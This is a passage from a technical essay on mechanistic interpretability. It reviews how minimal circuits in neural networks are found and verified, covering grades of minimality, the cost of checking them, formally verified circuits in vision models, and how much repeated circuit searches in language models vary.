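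Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the modified model with a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices, and after some fine-tuning the modified GPT-2 predicted text about as well as the weight-sparse model. The two models' circuits were broadly comparable on two tasks. But on choosing names and documenting Python functions, removing the weight-sparse model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, while the modified GPT-2's circuits remained necessary.

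The comparison was uneven, so this result is weaker evidence against weight-sparse circuits than it seems. The search could choose only MLP neurons in the weight-sparse model, but it could also choose attention units in the replacement model. In ordinary GPT-2 small, attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing names, so a circuit without any could easily miss the mechanism. The weight-sparse model was also much denser than OpenAI's sparsest models, with about 32% of its block weights nonzero compared with about 0.1% in theirs. A fair test would let the search choose attention nodes in both models, and would first confirm that each intact model can do the task.

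## Whether a small circuit is a minimal one

Gao and colleagues describe their method as pruning a model to "the smallest circuit which achieves a target loss", but their search can't guarantee that the circuit it finds is the smallest. A smaller one may exist inside it or elsewhere in the network. The 16-fold size advantage of weight-sparse models therefore comes from comparing circuits that may all contain unneeded parts. Such parts also mislead anyone who reads a circuit diagram and assumes that every node in it is needed.

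### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They take the weakest from a 2025 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. Let $P(S)$ mean that the circuit $S$ passes some test, for example that its task loss is at most 0.15 when all other nodes are ablated. A circuit that passes is

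- *quasi-minimal* if at least one of its nodes is indispensable, so that $P(S \setminus \{i\})$ is false for some $i$ in $S$;
- *locally minimal* if every node is indispensable by itself, so that $P(S \setminus \{i\})$ is false for every $i$ in $S$;
- *subset-minimal* if $P(S')$ is false for every proper subset $S'$ of $S$;
- *cardinality-minimal* if $P(S')$ is false for every circuit $S'$ in the whole network with fewer nodes than $S$.

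Local minimality is what a researcher can establish by deleting nodes one at a time. It is easy to mistake for subset-minimality. Suppose that a network's output is $A + C + D$, where $D = -C$. As in the previous section's example, $A$ is $3t$ and $C$ is $5s$, where $t$ gives the right answer, $s$ is an unrelated fact, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

| Nodes kept | Output | Task loss | Passes at 0.15 |
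|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and D | $3t$ | 0.05 | yes |
| A and C | $3t + 5s$ | 1.06 | no |
| A and D | $3t - 5s$ | 1.06 | no |
| C and D | 0 | 0.69 | no |
| A | $3t$ | 0.05 | yes |

The circuit {A, C, D} is not minimal, because A alone does the task just as well. Deleting one node at a time doesn't reveal this, since removing any of the three breaks the circuit. C and D cancel each other, so removing only one leaves the other's effect in place.

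Three more nodes are enough to separate all four grades. Let E track indentation, which has no effect on the answer. Let F write $3t + 5u$ and G write $-5u$, where $u$ is another unrelated fact. Each circuit below outputs $3t$:

| Circuit | Highest grade | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D and E | quasi-minimal | E can be left out |
| A, C and D | locally minimal | C and D can be left out together |
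| F and G | subset-minimal | A does the task with one node |
| A | cardinality-minimal | |

### When single deletions are enough

If the test is *monotone*, meaning that adding nodes to a passing circuit never makes it fail, then deleting nodes one at a time is enough to check that a passing circuit $S$ is subset-minimal. Suppose a smaller circuit $S'$ inside $S$ passes, and let $i$ be a node of $S$ that $S'$ leaves out. Then $S \setminus \{i\}$ contains $S'$, so it passes too. Therefore, if $S$ fails after every single-node deletion, no smaller circuit inside $S$ passes.

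The three-node network violates monotonicity because {A} passes the test but adding C makes it fail. Task loss under mean or zero ablation is therefore not a monotone test in general.

In the adversarial test described earlier, a circuit must pass whatever deleted nodes an adversary restores. The test is monotone, meaning that adding a node can't make a passing circuit fail, because doing so only removes one of the adversary's choices. In the three-node network, the adversary makes {A} fail by restoring C, and only the full set {A, C, D} passes. That set is therefore minimal under adversarial ablation, even though it has more nodes than it needs under ordinary ablation. Monotonicity is guaranteed only if the adversary always finds the worst set of nodes to restore, and gradient ascent doesn't always find it.

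### What it costs to find and check a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues count how many tests each grade requires. A binary search is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit. The researcher lists the nodes in some order, deletes the first half of the list, and then deletes more if the remaining nodes pass the test or fewer if they fail. The search ends at a node whose deletion turns a pass into a failure. With 1,000 nodes, this takes about 10 tests.

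Trying to delete each node of a 1,000-node circuit once takes 1,000 tests and gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotone. If it isn't, a node that was needed early in the sweep may become removable later. Repeating the sweep until no single node can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit after at most 500,500 tests.

Without monotonicity, checking for subset-minimality takes much more computation. Any of the $2^k - 1$ proper subsets of a $k$-node circuit could pass, so a researcher who knows nothing else about the network has to test them all. For a 30-node circuit, that is about a billion tests. The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes, so a researcher could test all 4,095 proper subsets on the task's prompts, but Gao and colleagues don't report doing so.

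Cardinality-minimality is harder still, because the circuit must be compared with every smaller circuit in the network. Even with a monotone test, proving that no 11-node circuit can replace a 12-node one in a network of 1,000 nodes could mean ruling out about $2 \times 10^{25}$ candidates. Better algorithms can skip most of them in some networks, but probably not in all. Suppose every node carries the right answer, and the output stage passes it on only if at least one node survives from each of several overlapping groups. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set of nodes with a member in every group. Finding it is the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

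### Proofs that cover ranges of values

These counts treat each test as a single step. Usually that step is an average over a finite list of prompts, and a circuit can pass on all of them and fail on inputs that differ only slightly. Hadad and colleagues replace the list with a proof. Let $f_M(z)$ be the intact model's logit for the correct class on input $z$, and let $f_S(z \mid \alpha)$ be the circuit's logit when the deleted nodes have the values $\alpha$. They require

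$$\left| f_S(z \mid \alpha) - f_M(z) \right| \le \delta$$

for every $z$ in a continuous range $Z$ and every $\alpha$ that the deleted nodes take on some input in a range $Z'$. In their experiments, both ranges consist of all images whose pixels differ from a given image by at most a small amount.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one larger network and pass it to a *verifier*, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so some queries run out of time. They go through the network from the last layer to the first and delete a node only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still passes.

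They tested four small vision networks. The nodes were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which detect one pattern across the image, in the other three. In the first set of experiments, they set deleted nodes to zero and varied only the input. They compared the proven circuits with circuits from the same sweep using ordinary tests on three images:

| Task | Nodes in network | Nodes in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold over the range | Nodes in proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
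|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most ordinary circuits stop matching the model when the image is changed in nearly invisible ways. Adding one to three nodes on average prevented this. But the failure rate depends heavily on how closely the outputs must match. On the digits, 73% of ordinary circuits held when they only had to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. When the range of image changes was five times as wide, the proven digit circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

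The second set of experiments kept the input fixed and varied the replacement values. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole range of these values. Passing this test means less than it seems to, because the replacement values come from slightly altered copies of the same image, so a deleted node keeps most of its information about that image. The average proven digit circuit shrank from 23.2 neurons to 11.3 as the copies became more similar to the original. When Hadad and colleagues varied inputs and replacement values together, one run returned an empty circuit. Gao and colleagues' ablation removes a node's information about the current input, so it is a different test and, in this respect, a harder one.

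The proof of subset-minimality also has a gap. Hadad and colleagues show that their combined test is monotone if $Z'$ contains $Z$ and the values that two groups of nodes take on different inputs can always occur together on a single input. The three-node network shows why the second condition is needed. If we keep only A and take the values of C and D from one other prompt, C and D still cancel and A passes. If we also keep C, its value comes from the current prompt while D's comes from the other, so they often fail to cancel.

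An ordinary layered network can't meet that condition unless its later layers are constant. Its first layer determines its second, so first-layer values from one image can't occur with different second-layer values from another. All four networks have several layers, and Hadad and colleagues don't say how they meet the condition. This doesn't affect their proofs that each circuit matches the model, but it doesn't strictly follow that the circuits are subset-minimal. The difference may rarely matter over such narrow ranges.

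They also have an algorithm for cardinality-minimal circuits, which again assumes a monotone test. It looks for *blocking sets*, groups of nodes whose deletion breaks the intact model. Every passing circuit must include at least one node from each blocking set. Otherwise the circuit would survive in full after the deletion, and monotonicity would require the damaged model to pass. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

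1. Find all blocking sets of one node, then of two, and so on.
2. After each round, compute the smallest set of nodes that includes a member of every blocking set found so far.
3. If that set passes the test, it is a smallest possible circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, and the search continues with larger blocking sets.

In the toy network with the duplicates A and B, the pair is a blocking set, so the smallest circuit contains A or B.

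Hadad and colleagues ran this on 50 images of digits and considered blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the circuit from the ordinary sweep was as small as the lower bound, so no smaller one could exist. No circuit was smaller than the bound; one that was would have been a sign that the test wasn't monotone. The number of sets of up to three grows from 6,579 in a network of 34 neurons to about 167 million in a network of 1,000 nodes. Verifiers also still work poorly on transformers, so these guarantees can't yet be obtained for OpenAI's sparse models.

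### How far the weight-sparse circuits fall short

Gao and colleagues end their search by bisecting on the number of nodes. They probably keep the nodes with the highest mask values, in which case this step is the binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit. It shows that the circuit needs its lowest-ranked node when all the others are present, but it doesn't show whether any of the other nodes are needed.

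The gradient search can do better than deleting nodes one at a time, because it adjusts all the switches together. In the three-node network, turning C down slightly helps on half the prompts as much as it hurts on the other half, and the same is true of D. Task loss therefore has no net effect on either switch, while the penalty per node lowers both. The search may then delete the pair, though this isn't guaranteed in a real network.

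Gao and colleagues describe removing leftover nodes by hand only for the circuits they interpreted, so the sizes in the 16-fold comparison are best read as upper bounds on the smallest circuits. Sparse models' true advantage is smaller than 16-fold if the search leaves proportionally more unneeded parts in dense models, and larger if it leaves proportionally more in sparse ones.

For the bracket-counting circuit, they also merged nodes that seemed redundant, such as the layer 2 and layer 3 writes to channel 1249. A linear replacement undid about 83% of the increase in loss from zeroing the layer 3 write and about 78% of the increase from zeroing the last MLP block, based on the loss figures given earlier.

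These figures support the redundancy claim, though the remaining 17% to 22% could include something that matters on other inputs. One head in layer 3 does essentially the same computation as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. Gao and colleagues say they removed the block "mostly for simplicity". The channels and neurons they left out of the diagram have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the six channels they describe.

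The four grades also don't cover merged circuits, because they only compare subsets of the model's own nodes. Suppose two nodes each write $1.5t$. Together they reach a loss of 0.05, but either one alone has a loss of 0.20 and fails, so the pair is subset-minimal. Doubling one node's output lets it pass alone. The merged circuit is a simpler description of what the model does, but the model contains no node of that strength. Gao and colleagues say they rescaled nodes only where the computation seemed truly redundant.

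Minimality also depends on what one counts. Gao and colleagues prune nodes but report the number of edges, so a circuit with no removable nodes can still contain many removable edges. An attention query and its matching key also count as two nodes because each has its own pruning switch, even though the two usually work as a pair. Gao and colleagues now think each pair should have shared one switch.

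### Comparing each edge with an irrelevant one

With real prompts, deleting almost any edge changes the output a little, so a researcher needs a way to decide which changes are too small to matter. Shi and colleagues do this by adding presumably irrelevant edges and measuring the effect of removing them.

For an edge $e$ in a circuit $C$, they measure the average size of the change in score when they remove it:

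$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\left|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\right|.$$

They then build many *inflated* circuits, each with one random extra path through the network, and remove one of the new edges from each. If edge $e$ matters, removing it should have a larger effect than 90% of these removals. If the data contradict this even after correcting for testing many edges, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge and fails the test.

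Of the six circuits Shi and colleagues tested, the two hand-written ones passed, as did the induction circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation. The other two, both from GPT-2 small, failed. One chooses names, and the other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and about 50% from the year circuit without reducing how well either matched the model.

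Removing more edges from the name circuit sometimes made its match to the model worse and then better again. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that lower the model's score for the right name. If a circuit loses such a head but keeps the heads it opposes, it may favor the right name more strongly than the full model does. Removing one of the opposed heads as well can bring the circuit back closer to the model. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between C and D, but in a trained language model, so monotonicity can fail in practice too.

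The test is useful for finding unneeded edges, but it can't certify a circuit as subset-minimal because it removes only one edge at a time. C and D would both pass, since removing either has a large effect. The test can also be too lenient. The documentation circuit passed, but Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without harm. Almost none of the random edges in that small model had any effect, so even a tiny effect looked large by comparison.

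Nobody seems to have applied the test to weight-sparse circuits. Random paths may be a poor comparison for these circuits, because most of the paths would be inactive on any given task, so nearly every edge in the circuit would pass. Adding paths that share active nodes with the circuit would make the test harder to pass.

### When several circuits pass

A network can have more than one cardinality-minimal circuit. For example, the duplicates A and B are each a one-node circuit, so searching more thoroughly gives no reason to choose one over the other.

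*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) searched for copying circuits in dense language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a prompt of the form "A B C D ... A B C", the model should predict "D". The prompts used tokens from one of four bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. Running a standard search three times for each model and kind of prompt produced 75 circuits, which show how much the results of a search can vary.

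Circuits for rare tokens had different edges from circuits for common ones and were consistently larger, but the model seems to copy both kinds of token in the same way. The edges generally worked across frequency bands, and swapping internal activations between bands left the copying intact, as one would expect if the activations had the same meaning. The study calls the apparent difference in mechanism *phantom specialization*. Repeated searches on the same kind of prompt also returned different edges, so at least some of the structural variation comes from the search.

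The study also tested whether its methods could detect a real difference, using small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the methods detected the differences in both structure and behavior. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave the same pattern as the copying task.

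So different circuits for one task can be compatible explanations. If they behave alike on new inputs and their internal activations are interchangeable, each probably captures part of one redundant mechanism. If they behave differently, as the circuits from Drori's 100 pruning runs did, at most one can describe the rule that the model mainly follows. The evidence for a shared mechanism is limited because the copying study didn't examine differences between token positions or between features inside a component. A model could still treat rare and common tokens differently at that finer level, which is closer to the level of Gao and colleagues' nodes.

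Some ways of running a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Two circuits with different edges can then look equally complete because both include many edges that the search rejected. Gao and colleagues' masks fall between the two methods. They delete any connection to a node outside the circuit but keep all connections between nodes inside it.

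The study recommends repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This seems to work well for copying, given the success of the shared core described earlier, but it could fail when a network has exact duplicates. If half the runs return A and half return B, neither has a majority, and the shared core is empty even though every individual circuit passes. For weight-sparse models, it would be better to report how often each node appears across runs, then delete the frequently chosen nodes together from the intact model, which would expose the duplicates.
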